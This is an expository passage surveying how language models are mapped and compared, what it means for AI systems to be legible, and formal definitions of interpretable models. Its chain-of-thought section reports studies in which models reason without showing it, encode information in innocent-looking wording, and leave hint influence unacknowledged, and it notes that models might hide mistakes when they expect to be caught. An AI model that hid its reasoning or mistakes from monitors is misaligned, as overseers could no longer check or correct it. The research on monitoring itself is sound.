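where P₁ and P₂ are the frequencies with which the models produce a given continuation, and the sums run over all prompts and continuations. The distance is −log S. Suppose there is one prompt with two continuations, which one model produces 80 and 20 per cent of the time and another 50 and 50. Then S = 0.5/√(0.68 × 0.5) ≈ 0.86, and the distance is about 0.15.

Yax and colleagues applied this method to 111 open and 45 closed models. They recovered the known family tree of five Mistral descendants exactly using the mathematics prompts, but got the wrong root, with the right branches, using the code prompts. Some of OpenAI's older GPT-3 models fell near open models trained on Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, which suggests that they shared training data. Chat interfaces add their own text to each prompt, which makes comparisons harder, so Yax and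 colleagues analysed most of the closed models separately.

They also ran a stricter test of prediction, leaving out an entire model family rather than a random set of models. They fitted a formula on the other families and used it to predict the missing family's benchmark scores. The average correlation was 0.68, which corresponds to about half of the variation in scores. This is well below the log-likelihood map's figures. Some of the gap may come from the cruder measurements, since a few thousand short samples contain less information than 10,000 exact probabilities. But the result also fits the suspicion that nearly identical models inflate the results of random splits. The predictions were still far better than chance, so position does carry some information across families.

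### From capability axes to demand scales

Benchmark scores can supply the axes of a map. Researchers fitting earlier scaling laws had to train a series of models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) instead used about 100 existing models. It found that performance across many tasks depended on a model's position in a capability space with only a few dimensions. Model families differed in how much computing power they needed to reach a given position. One family might need twice as much as another, but models at the same position would perform similarly.

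This made it possible to predict the performance of stronger models from weaker ones, which a random split doesn't test. Ruan and colleagues report that several abilities that seem to emerge abruptly follow a smooth S-shaped curve that can be predicted from small models. They also used GPT-4's results on simpler tests to predict how well it would do as an agent. This prediction required results from GPT-4 itself, so it could not have been made before the model existed.

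The axes that researchers extract from a collection of models can change when new models are added. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) cites two such analyses of language models, only months apart, that found different factors. Zhou and colleagues instead define their scales in writing and score the questions on them before measuring the models.

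"General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power" defines 18 scales, including logical reasoning, modelling other minds and knowledge of natural science. Each question is rated on every scale from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. One scale, volume, measures the length of a task, because longer tasks give a model more chances to make a mistake. A model that gets a simple sum right 95 per cent of the time gets ten sums all right only about 60 per cent of the time, although ten sums take no more mathematical skill than one. A separate score records how hard the answer is to guess. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people on a sample.

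A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose demands on other scales are no higher. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. A model's ability should stay roughly the same when harder questions or other models are added, though harder questions would lower its average score.

The abilities help to explain results that look contradictory. In the journal version of the paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) consider a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek that scored 90.5 per cent on one supposed test of reasoning and 13.3 per cent on another. Its abilities in three kinds of reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. Typical questions on the first test demand reasoning at level 2 or below, while those on the second demand around 4 and sometimes 5. The model scored 59.1 per cent on a third test, although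 the reasoning was fairly easy, because the questions also required a lot of scientific knowledge.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models to estimate whether the model would answer a question correctly, using the question's ratings as input. They compared these predictors with a language model fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text, and with a predictor based on averaged word representations. The table gives the probability that a predictor ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

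| New to the predictor | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual questions | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Predictions based on the ratings rank questions no better than the fine-tuned model's on familiar tasks, but they do better on unfamiliar ones. Their probabilities are also more reliable. On new benchmarks they were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model. Six of the 18 scales predict almost as well as the full set. *Scales++* (2025) uses the ratings to choose small sets of questions that make testing cheaper.

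### How far the maps extend

The main objection to measured maps is that they cover only existing models, mostly of one architecture. All eight open families that Yax and colleagues list are transformers. A formula fitted to transformers might depend on something they all share, and leaving out one transformer family at a time wouldn't reveal that dependence. The tests on unseen tasks don't resolve the objection either, because each predictor was already trained on the same model's answers to other questions.

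Even within this one architecture, predictions were less accurate on new benchmarks than on familiar questions, mainly for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The ranking score fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1. Zhou and colleagues blame a shortage of very hard questions and incomplete coverage of the range of demands, and expect better data to recover much of the lost accuracy. They may be right, but o1 was the strongest model they tested and is now old. They plan to extend the scales upwards by rating the hardest questions again on a second scale, from 5 to 10 or more.

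The objection affects some maps more than others. A log-likelihood map can't include a system that doesn't assign probabilities to texts, such as a chess program, and outsiders usually can't compute the list for a closed model. PhyloLM needs only written output, and the demand scales need only answers that someone can mark, so both could include a language system with a completely new architecture. Only tests on such systems can show whether their positions would predict the same things as a transformer's.

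Designing new systems is harder still. Raup's four numbers are enough to draw a shell that no animal has grown, but an engineer can't tell from a list of 10,000 log-probabilities how to build a model that has them, or whether one is possible. Within a family of models, the map is more useful for design. Oyama and colleagues made 36 models by blending the parameters of three relatives of Llama 2 in different proportions, and the blends formed a continuous, slightly bent grid on the map. An engineer could use this to aim for a point between existing relatives, though not for one far outside them.

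This matters mainly to someone preparing for a new kind of system. It matters little to someone choosing among a million fine-tuned models, because the next model will probably have close relatives on the map. The most informative test would fix a map on a set date and use it to predict the benchmark results of model families released later, before anyone had run the benchmarks. The map would also have to predict better than a simple guess from each model's size and release date, since newer models tend to score higher anyway.

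So far the predictions mostly concern test scores, which show what a model can do more than what it tends to do. Even TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats common errors, so a model could score well and still hide its own mistakes. In *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a co-author of the demand-scales paper hopes to extend the method to such tendencies. They would be harder to measure, because a question's difficulty is fairly easy to rate from its text, but whether a model hides a mistake may depend on what it predicts will happen if someone finds out.

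## What it means for an AI system to be legible

Researchers can place a model on a measured map without understanding it, so whether people can understand a system is a separate question. Yax and colleagues, for example, placed closed models using only short samples of text the models wrote.

### A relation with four places

An AI system is legible to a given reader, for a given question about the system, if the reader can reliably work out the right answer within a set limit on effort. The reader's tools and access count as part of the reader, so an engineer with the source code and a customer with only the finished app are different readers.

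A lender might use a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. If every path has 20 questions, the tree has 2²⁰ endings, or about a million. A clerk can find out whether the tree would approve a particular applicant by answering 20 questions. To find out whether it ever treats two people differently when only their postcodes differ, the clerk might have to check every ending. At five seconds each, that would take about 36 working weeks, though a computer could do it in seconds. The tree is therefore legible to the clerk for the first task, but not for the second unless the clerk has a computer. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes the same gap between the size of a tree and the work of a single prediction.

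Safety researchers can make legibility easier to achieve by limiting who has to understand the system. *An analytic perspective on AI alignment* proposes that transparency only has to inform developers, not the public, because developers presumably won't release a system they know to be catastrophic. This seems reasonable for outcomes that would be as bad for the developers as for everyone else, but less so for harms that fall mainly on other people. In those cases, a regulator may want to check the system independently.

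### Six informal senses

Researchers use several words for roughly this idea. Most of them differ in the question they fix.

| Sense | Question | Typical reader |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | What does the system output for this input, worked out by hand? | A person with the full description |
| Decomposability | What does this input, parameter or step stand for? | A person with the full description |
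| Algorithmic transparency | What will the training procedure produce on new data? | A mathematician |
| Explainability | Why did the system give this output? | A user, or someone the decision affects |
| Predictability | What will the system do next? | Anyone who has watched it |
| Formal verifiability | Can the system ever break this rule? | A proof-checking program |

The first three come from Lipton, who argues that none of the kinds of model usually called "interpretable" is interpretable by nature. A deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to simulate than a compact neural network. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) agrees that no kind of model is always or never simulatable. Researchers have no standard way to measure simulatability. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used a multiple-choice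 survey about what a formula would output, while *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) simply limits the depth of its decision trees.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) turns Lipton's three notions into levels, so that a simulatable model must also be decomposable and algorithmically transparent. However, a model can be simulatable without meeting the other two conditions. Suppose a bank scores customers with the formula 3a − 2b + 1, where a and b are columns whose names the bank has removed. The formula is simulatable because a schoolchild could compute the score, but it is not decomposable because nobody outside the bank could say what a or b stands for. Its simplicity also reveals nothing about the procedure that produced it, which might give a different formula on every run.

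The lender's tree is decomposable because each of its questions is in plain words, but it is not simulatable as a whole because there are a million of them. Even parts with plain meanings can mislead. Lipton gives the example of flu and vaccination. Suppose a town has 1,000 old and 1,000 young people, and vaccination halves the risk of flu, from 20 to 10 per cent for the old and from 4 to 2 per cent for the young. If 800 of the old and 100 of the young are vaccinated, about 9 per cent of vaccinated people catch flu, against 7 per cent of the others. A linear model that ignores age will therefore give vaccination a weight that raises the predicted risk, while one that includes age will give it a weight that lowers it. Both weights are easy to read, but a reader who took the first as advice would skip a vaccine that halves their risk.

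Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, concerns training. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. A linear model with 50,000 elaborately engineered inputs can have this property without being simulatable or decomposable. Later work often uses the term differently. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies it to nearest-neighbour methods, which copy the label of the most similar stored case, because it is clear how they produce an output. A claim that a system is algorithmically transparent may therefore refer to its training or to how it produces outputs.

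People are explainable without being transparent in any of Lipton's three senses. They give reasons for their decisions, but the process that produces the reasons may be separate from the one that produces the decision. Lipton mentions college admissions, where talk of leadership or originality has often disguised discrimination. A cipher is transparent but not explainable. Anyone can learn the steps and carry them out by hand, but the only answer to why a message came out as certain letters is the whole calculation.

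A system can be predictable while its workings remain obscure. For example, the demand ratings of Zhou and colleagues can be used to predict which questions a model will get right without examining its internals. A reader can also understand a rule completely without being able to foresee its results. One such rule, applied repeatedly to a whole number, halves the number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds one. Starting from 26, this reaches 1 in 10 steps. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. This difference is not apparent from the rule, and the practical way to discover it is to do the arithmetic.

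It can be possible to formally verify a property of a system without understanding how the system works. Suppose a network with billions of parameters steers a car, and a final line of code replaces any angle above 30 degrees with 30 and any below −30 with −30. A program can prove that the command never exceeds 30 degrees in either direction, although nobody knows why the network steers as it does. By contrast, a three-rule hiring checklist is easy to follow and explain, but no program can verify that it is fair until somebody defines fairness precisely.

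### JavaScript, sheep and Solomonoff induction

"Legible" probably doesn't name a single property, because a system can be legible for some questions and not for others. To a programmer who knows nothing about microchips, a program in JavaScript, the language that runs on most web pages, is legible for most questions because the language specifies what each instruction does on any chip. The programmer can work out which button submits a form without thinking about transistors. But JavaScript gives 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004, and to understand why, the programmer has to learn how computers store fractions in binary. A lower layer matters only for questions that the rules of the layer above don't answer.

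Neural networks have no manual like JavaScript's, so engineers who thoroughly understand the chips and the arithmetic still can't answer many of the questions users care about.

How legible a system is depends on who is observing it and what they want to know. A farmer may know which ewe will reject her lamb and how the flock will react to a dog, while a vet can work out from a blood test why one sheep is losing weight. Neither can answer all the other's questions, so we can't simply say that sheep are more legible to one of them. A passer-by knows much less than either, but can still tell that a sheep is eating. The farmer's knowledge also depends on this year's sheep being much like last year's. Similarly, experienced users of an AI model have a feel for its habits, but that feel may become unreliable when the developer replaces the model.

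Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor that weights every program by its length, can be defined in a paragraph, and theorems limit how many mistakes it makes. It is therefore legible to a mathematician who wants to know how fast its errors die out, but probably not to someone who wants to know why it predicts that the next bit will be 1. The short programs behind its predictions may be as hard to read as a neural network, because a shortest program has no comments, helpful names, or redundancy that might reveal its structure.

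Solomonoff induction counts as legible and deep learning does not, because Solomonoff induction comes with much stronger guarantees about the result. A short definition is not enough to make a system legible, since the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters also fits in a paragraph.

### From "legible" to "open to formal analysis"

One way to avoid these difficulties is to replace "legible" with "can be analysed by formal methods that show what it can and can't do". This criterion captures the advantage of Solomonoff induction and does not depend on how code looks to a human reader, but SAT solvers show that it doesn't fully answer what makes a system legible.

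A SAT solver looks for values of true-or-false variables that satisfy every condition in a list. For example, "A or B", "not A or B" and "not B or C" are all satisfied if B and C are true. With 300 variables there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, yet solvers often handle problems with many thousands of variables. They use rules of thumb to choose which variable to try next, and they record the reason for each dead end to avoid repeating it.

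SAT solvers are themselves tools of formal analysis, and much about them can be proved. If a solver finds a solution, anyone can check it. If there is none, many solvers write out a proof that another program can check. But users also want to know whether the solver will finish in a useful time, and nobody has a general theory of which problems solvers' heuristics make easy. "What it can do" surely includes finishing in time, so by the new definition a SAT solver is only partly legible.

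The definition is also too generous, since it counts the network with the capped steering angle as legible just because we can formally prove what it can't do. Both problems arise because the definition doesn't specify which question about the system is being asked. It also doesn't specify who or what has to read the answer. In 2016, three researchers used a SAT solver to settle a problem about Pythagorean triples, and the proof took up about 200 terabytes, so a program could check it but no person will ever read it.

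Some researchers want to design systems to be legible to proof tools. *Abstraction boundaries and bubbles of legibility* proposes rebuilding parts of the world so that automated reasoning works well inside them, with well-defined interfaces to everything outside. *Codesign for legibility to AI and everyone else* similarly suggests changing the world to make it easier to model, instead of only improving the model. Both proposals rely on the fact that a system's legibility depends on its environment as well as on how it works. They help least when people want a system because it can cope with a messy world.

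### Powerful, feasible and legible

According to one conjecture, an AI system can have at most two of three virtues: power, feasibility and legibility. Deep learning is powerful and feasible but not legible. Solomonoff induction is powerful and arguably legible, but no computer can run it. Hand-written rules are feasible and legible but far weaker than large models at most tasks. An older version of the idea appears in the Nautilus article *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*, which describes a chart by David Gunning of DARPA, the US defence research agency. The chart shows deep networks as the least understandable of modern methods and decision trees as the most understandable.

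The three examples support the conjecture less than they seem to, because "legible" doesn't mean the same thing in all of them. Hand-written rules are legible because people can follow them, while Solomonoff induction is legible because mathematicians can prove theorems about it. If legibility requires that people can follow how a system reaches its answers, Solomonoff induction probably isn't legible either, which would leave no example of a system that is both powerful and legible, feasible or not.

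Nautilus gives a more general reason to expect a trade-off. Requiring a model to be interpretable adds a constraint, and the best model that meets a constraint can't be better than the best model overall. But it can be equally good, and training does not find the best model overall. *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* also reports a proof that powerful computable predictors must be complex, though a complex system can still be legible for many questions.

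A single system with all three virtues would refute the conjecture, provided that someone set the standards beforehand. For example, the system might have to match the best neural networks on a broad set of tasks and cost at most ten times as much to run. Engineers who did not build it would study its workings for a week, then predict its behaviour in new situations, such as whether it will report a failed test. They would have to predict better than people who had only watched it, since otherwise the result would show only that the system is predictable. A method that made an existing network pass this test would also refute the conjecture. A small, readable model that does one task would not qualify, because it lacks the required power.

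### Chain of thought

People can sometimes follow what a system writes even when they can't follow how it works inside. For language models, the most useful example is the *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the text can be part of the computation. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) saw this as an opportunity to check models for an intention to misbehave. They also warned that the opportunity might be fragile and that some misbehaviour would still go unnoticed.

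In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) scored chains of thought from 0 to 4 on two scales. *Legibility*, in their narrower sense, means that the person who asked the question could follow the text. *Coverage* means that the text contains all the reasoning this person would need to reach the same answer. A complete proof in Chinese would have full coverage but no legibility for someone who reads only English. Emmons and colleagues had a language model score the chains of thought of five models on hard problems that the models had solved. Average legibility was between 97 and 99.9 per cent of the maximum, and average coverage was between 95 and 99.4 per cent.

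These figures are now best treated as a baseline from 2025, because better models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Emmons and colleagues deliberately chose problems hard enough that models had to reason in writing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested this ability with mathematics problems, measuring their difficulty by how long a strong student would need. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, the hardest problems that earlier models could solve without written working would take the student about 6 minutes. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the figure was about 40 minutes. A 20-minute problem might therefore no longer force a model to show its reasoning.

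AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they anticipated. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding of "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in Astra. Google DeepMind also found its newest model harder to monitor than earlier ones, though it still described the reasoning as legible and informative. OpenAI told Axios that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that nobody had intended this (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026).

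The mathematics result shows what a model can do without written reasoning, but it doesn't measure how often the model leaves reasoning out in ordinary use. Long tasks may still require many written steps. But a more capable model needs fewer of them, so the trend doesn't depend on anyone trying to hide anything. Developers could also remove the written steps on purpose. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes *latent* reasoning, in which the intermediate steps are lists of numbers that the model never turns into words.

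Shortening a model's reasoning affects some readers more than others. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) describes experiments in which one model received another's reasoning. Strong models could use compact reasoning almost without loss, while weaker ones sometimes failed to give an answer that the text already stated. A strong model might therefore be able to monitor reasoning that a person or a cheaper monitor could no longer follow. Legibility also depends on access, since a developer may be able to read a chain of thought that its customers cannot see. *Beyond Training* (2026) found in May 2026 that OpenAI's customers received summaries of the reasoning, while Anthropic offered several settings and left the reasoning out by default for some models.

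Even a full and readable chain of thought may not match the computation behind the answer. Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways this can happen. The model may settle on an answer first and justify it afterwards, may need the extra computation that writing allows but not the content of what it writes, or may carry information in word choices that look innocent. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) demonstrates the second by showing that leading models can use meaningless filler text to do more computation before they answer.

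*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) measured the mismatch between models' reasoning and their final answers by giving openly available models misleading hints. When a model's reasoning acknowledged that a hint had influenced it, the final answer did not mention this in 55.4 per cent of cases. In 11.8 per cent of the cases where a hint had an influence, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it. Reading the text more carefully would not have revealed the influence in those cases, so a monitor may need to examine the model's activations instead.

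## Defining interpretability by symmetries

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on interpretable AI generally uses words such as "simulatable" and "explainable" to describe what people want from a model, without showing engineers how to build one. The paper proposes a formal definition that is meant to lead directly to designs. Later papers in the same programme restate the definition as a set of symmetries, derive architectures from them, and test the result on language models.

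### Two routes to the same answer

The definition builds on the familiar idea that people understand a model if they can predict its results. Suppose a model m receives two numbers, X₁ and X₂, that describe a picture of a digit, and returns a number Y. A user has a translation τ for these numbers, in which X₁ = 1 means "this is a one", X₂ = 1 means "this is red", and Y = 1 means "this number is even". The user also knows that zero is even and one is odd.

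| Picture | X₁ | X₂ | Model's Y | Y translated | User's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red zero | 0 | 1 | 1 | Even | Even |
| Black zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | Even | Even |
| Black one | 1 | 0 | 0 | Odd | Odd |

There are two routes to an answer about the black zero. We can run the model on (0, 0), get 1, and translate that as "even". Or we can translate (0, 0) as "not a one, not red" and let the user work out that the number is even. The model is interpretable to this user if both routes give the same answer for every input x:

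τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)),

where h is the user's own way of reasoning. Barbiero and colleagues call this condition *inference equivariance*. It depends on the translation as well as the model. If both values of X₁ meant "this is a one", the user would answer "odd" every time and be wrong about both zeros.

By this definition, any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable user and translation. A model can also be partly interpretable, if the routes give the same result for only some inputs.

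The table leaves out the red one, (1, 1). A model that returns 1 for everything except black ones would match all three rows and still call a red one even. To be certain, the user has to check every possible input. That means four rows here, but a 10-by-10 image with black and white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion checks a second, going through them would take about 40 trillion years. (*Foundations of Interpretable Models* puts the number above that of the atoms in the observable universe, which is too high by about 50 orders of magnitude, but the check is still infeasible.)

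Barbiero and colleagues shorten the check by compressing the input. If ten yes-or-no features contain everything in the pixels that matters for the answer, the table needs only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows, and each row covers every image with that combination of features. The features must also mean something to the user, and those that do are called *concepts*. A concept pairs a description with the set of things it is true of. A sound translation keeps that set the same, so "red" can become the Latin "rubrum" but not "unum", which means "one".

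This saves work only on the second half of the model, which goes from concepts to answer. The first half still has to compute the concepts from the pixels, and checking whether the model's "round" matches the user's "round" on every image still involves 2¹⁰⁰ images. Correct answers don't prove that the concepts match. A model could label every zero as a one and every one as a zero, then apply the parity rule in reverse. It would get every answer right with both concepts wrong, which researchers call a *reasoning shortcut*.

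### Three premises about a user

*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) concludes that being able to predict a model is necessary for interpretability but not enough. It adds three more symmetries: the model should discard irrelevant information, its concepts should mean what the user's concepts mean, and it should belong to a class of functions that the user can reason about.

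Their example of the last requirement is a model that gives a high score when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A student who can only add up separate contributions can't represent this model. If setting either input alone to 1 raises the score by 4, the student expects setting both to 1 to raise it by 8, but the score is then the same as when both are 0. A researcher who can also include a correction for when both inputs are 1 can represent the model, so it is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

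Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, reorganise these ideas into three premises about a particular user:

- The model and the user share concepts.
- The model's output depends only on those concepts.
- The model combines the concepts in a way that the user can handle.

They turn each premise into a symmetry, and each symmetry into a constraint, a quantity that equals zero when the symmetry holds. Engineers can then add the three quantities C₁, C₂ and C₃ to the error that training minimises,

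task error + λ₁C₁ + λ₂C₂ + λ₃C₃,

where a larger λ means a heavier penalty. Alternatively, they can choose an architecture in which the quantities are always zero.

A model shares a concept with a user if its scores put objects in the same order as the user's. If a user rates the roundness of three apples as 2, 5 and 9, a model that rates them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.35 shares the concept, but one that rates them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3 does not, because it reverses the last two. The constraint penalises every reversed pair. To build the premise into the architecture, Barbiero and colleagues take the difference between the model's internal representations of the two objects in each pair, then compute weights that make the concept's score rise by 1 along every difference.

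The proof that this works covers only the pairs used to compute the weights, and it assumes that no difference is a combination of the others. That assumption fails when all three pairs of apples are included, because the difference between the first and third apples is the sum of the other two differences. The method still gives approximate weights in such cases, but the proof no longer guarantees the order.

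The second premise concerns the directions in which small changes to the input affect the output. Suppose the input has two coordinates, x and y, the only concept is x, and the output is 3x + 4y. The output rises fastest in the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the concept in the direction (1, 0). The overlap between them is 0.6, and the constraint is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. An output of 3x would score 0, and an output of 4y would score 1. For many concepts and outputs the formula becomes

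C₂ = 1 − ‖Q꜀ᵀQ_f‖² / r,

where Q꜀ and Q_f contain perpendicular unit directions that span the changes in the concepts and in the output, and r is the number of output directions. An architecture satisfies this premise automatically if it computes the output from the concepts and nothing else. Such a network is a *concept bottleneck model*.

For the third premise, we specify the functions a user can handle by giving a transformation that leaves them unchanged. For example, a straight line stays the same if we replace each value with the average of the values at equal distances on either side. For the function 2c at c = 3, the values one step away are 4 and 8, which average 6, the function's value at 3. For c², they are 4 and 16, which average 10 instead of 9. As the distance shrinks, the test becomes the condition that the second derivative is zero. Only linear functions satisfy this condition,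 so a user who thinks linearly gets a linear layer. A user who thinks in thresholds would get a function that is constant within each region, as in a decision tree.

Barbiero and colleagues used toy problems to compare penalties with built-in constraints. A network trained to copy a user's numerical ratings had the smallest average error but reversed the order of the most pairs, so accuracy on the ratings was a poor measure of whether the concept was shared. When they penalised violations of the second premise at a single point, the output followed the concept near that point but not elsewhere. When they built the premise into the architecture, the output followed the concept everywhere. This is true almost by definition, since a function computed only from a concept can't depend on anything else, but it shows why a penalty gives a weaker guarantee than an architecture.

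### Tests on existing models

Researchers can also use the constraints to test models that were not designed to satisfy them. Barbiero and colleagues colored copies of a handwritten digit in increasingly strong red and asked three models that process images and text which of two copies was redder. The models often disagreed with one another and with the true order. Two of them, Moondream2 and Qwen2, sometimes changed their answer when the two images swapped sides. This matters because researchers often use such models to label concepts automatically.

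The researchers then corrected Moondream2's ordering without retraining the model. They sorted a set of reference images by redness, matched each test image to the reference with the closest internal representation, and recovered the order perfectly. The model had evidently encoded how red each picture was but failed to turn this into a correct answer. The test covers only one very simple concept.

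To test the second premise, they asked the language model Qwen2.5 for predictions with a chain of thought, and measured whether the prediction depended only on the information behind that text. The scores were consistently above 0.8, on a scale from 0 (the premise holds) to 1 (the largest possible violation). They conclude that the prediction is largely independent of the information in the chain of thought.

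The measurement supports a somewhat weaker conclusion. A high score is evidence against treating the text as a complete explanation, but the text can still contribute to the answer. In the example with the output 3x + 4y, the concept x clearly matters, yet the score is 0.64 because y matters too. Similarly, a model's answer should depend on the question as well as on the reasoning written after it. Experiments that plant misleading hints and check whether the text acknowledges them give more direct evidence about what a chain of thought leaves out.

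The same test gave a very different result for Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters built around concepts. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens, and users can trace each token it generates to the input, to concepts people understand, and to training data. The model has about 33,000 supervised concepts, which come with labels, and about 101,000 unsupervised ones, which it learned without labels. As Barbiero and colleagues included more of the most active supervised concepts in the test, the score fell below 0.1 at about 500 concepts, or 1.5 per cent of the supervised ones.

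The reported score is apparently the square root of the constraint. When the researchers switched off all but 16 concepts and included K of those 16 in the test, the score followed √(1 − K/16), whereas the constraint itself would be 1 − K/16. A score of 0.1 therefore corresponds to 0.01 on the original scale and doesn't mean that a tenth of the prediction is unexplained. If the chain-of-thought scores use the same scale, 0.8 corresponds to 0.64.

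The researchers left the 101,000 unsupervised concepts out of the computation, so the result describes how the labelled part of the model works by itself and doesn't show that the complete model relies on 500 labelled concepts. The constraint also doesn't depend on what the concepts mean. In a two-dimensional space, any two concepts that vary in different directions give a score of zero for every possible output. A comparison with 500 random directions would show how much of the low score comes from the concepts themselves rather than their number.

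Even 500 concepts are too many for a person to inspect for each word. The model's predictions got worse with only 16 active, and Barbiero and colleagues do not recommend that setting.

A forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* raises a different worry. Guide Labs appears to train the model's internal features to match the labels, which the post compares to "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signals people use to inspect it. The model might learn to display the right labels without the labelled concepts affecting its decisions. The Steerling test partly answers this objection because it measures dependence, not just correct labels. But information could still reach the output through the unsupervised concepts, which the test excluded.

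### Concept bottlenecks and residuals

A concept bottleneck usually reduces accuracy, because a list of concepts leaves out some of the information in the input and no later step can recover it. If an apple's texture helps to identify it and the only concepts are roundness and size, even the best function of those two concepts will make some avoidable errors. Engineers can add a *residual*, a second path to the output that can use anything in the input. Barbiero and colleagues want the residual to meet two conditions.

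*Isolation* means the residual has no influence on how the concept part learns. Without isolation, the residual might learn to recognise apples by texture first, leaving little for the concept part to learn. To prevent this, engineers can train the concept part on its own errors and train the residual to correct what remains, without letting the residual's training change the concept part. Switching off the residual then leaves exactly the model they would have got by training the concept part alone.

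*Consistency* means that changing a concept has the same effect with or without the residual. If removing roundness lowers the concept part's score for "apple" by 0.5, it must also lower the full model's score by 0.5.

Neither condition limits how much the residual can change the prediction. Suppose the concept part gives a score of 2, which corresponds to an 88 per cent probability that the object is an apple. The residual then subtracts 3 because of the object's texture, which is not one of the concepts. The final score is −1, so the probability falls to 27 per cent and the prediction changes from apple to not apple. Removing roundness would still lower both scores by 0.5, and the residual need not have interfered with training.

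Barbiero and colleagues graded more than 50 methods on the three premises and on accuracy, isolation and consistency. No earlier method in their table guarantees the second and third premises and isolation, achieves full accuracy, and at least partly addresses consistency. They built one that does, much as Alshammari and colleagues filled an empty cell in their table of training methods.

They then trained four interpretable language models and an opaque one from scratch on text based on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. All five used the same small transformer design, with four layers and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. The interpretable models had 623 concepts, extracted from the text by an automatic procedure. The researchers compared the models by *perplexity*, which measures uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means a model is as uncertain, on average, as if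 it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

| Model | What can affect the output besides the concepts | Parameters (millions) | Perplexity on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | Has no separate concepts | 4.21 | Baseline |
| Plain concept bottleneck | Nothing | 4.92 | More than 10 times the baseline |
| Unconstrained residual | A residual with no restrictions | 9.78 | Within a small factor of the baseline |
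| Steerling-like | A residual that training discourages from interfering | 6.07 | Within a small factor of the baseline |
| Isolated residual | A residual that cannot affect the concept part's training and that training pushes towards consistency | 6.02 | Closest of the four to the baseline |

*The Standard Interpretable Model* claims in its abstract that interpretable models "match the performance" of equivalent opaque ones, but reports in its results section only that residuals close most of the gap. The best interpretable model also has 43 per cent more parameters than the opaque one.

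The researchers had also trained the isolated-residual model for consistency, and its concepts were more useful for control. Changing a concept in this model affected the next token about twice as much as in the model with an unrestricted residual. The effect was the same with the residual on or off, which is the aim of consistency training. Turning a group of related concepts on rather than off more than doubled the probability of the words associated with them.

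The Steerling-like model's concepts had the weakest average effect of the four, but suppressing a group of concepts cut the probability of the associated words almost to zero. The two kinds of model aren't directly comparable here, because interventions on the Steerling-like model insert information into early layers, and the rest of the network then processes it.

### Whether the trade-off is an artefact

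Barbiero and colleagues regard the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as "an artefact of model design", because their best model has a fully interpretable part and comes close to the opaque model in accuracy. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* also disputes that interpretability is a "tax on capability". The company reports that its training recipe worked across a thousandfold range of computing power, and that the internal representations of larger models matched human concepts better.

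The TinyStories results support a weaker claim, that accuracy and interpretability coexist in the same model only in the sense that different parts of it have them. With its residual switched off, the best interpretable model has roughly the same perplexity as the plain concept bottleneck, as isolation requires. The part that satisfies all three premises therefore has more than ten times the opaque model's perplexity, and the residual, which closes most of the gap, is itself an opaque network. While the residual is on, the complete model violates the second premise because its output depends on things other than the concepts.

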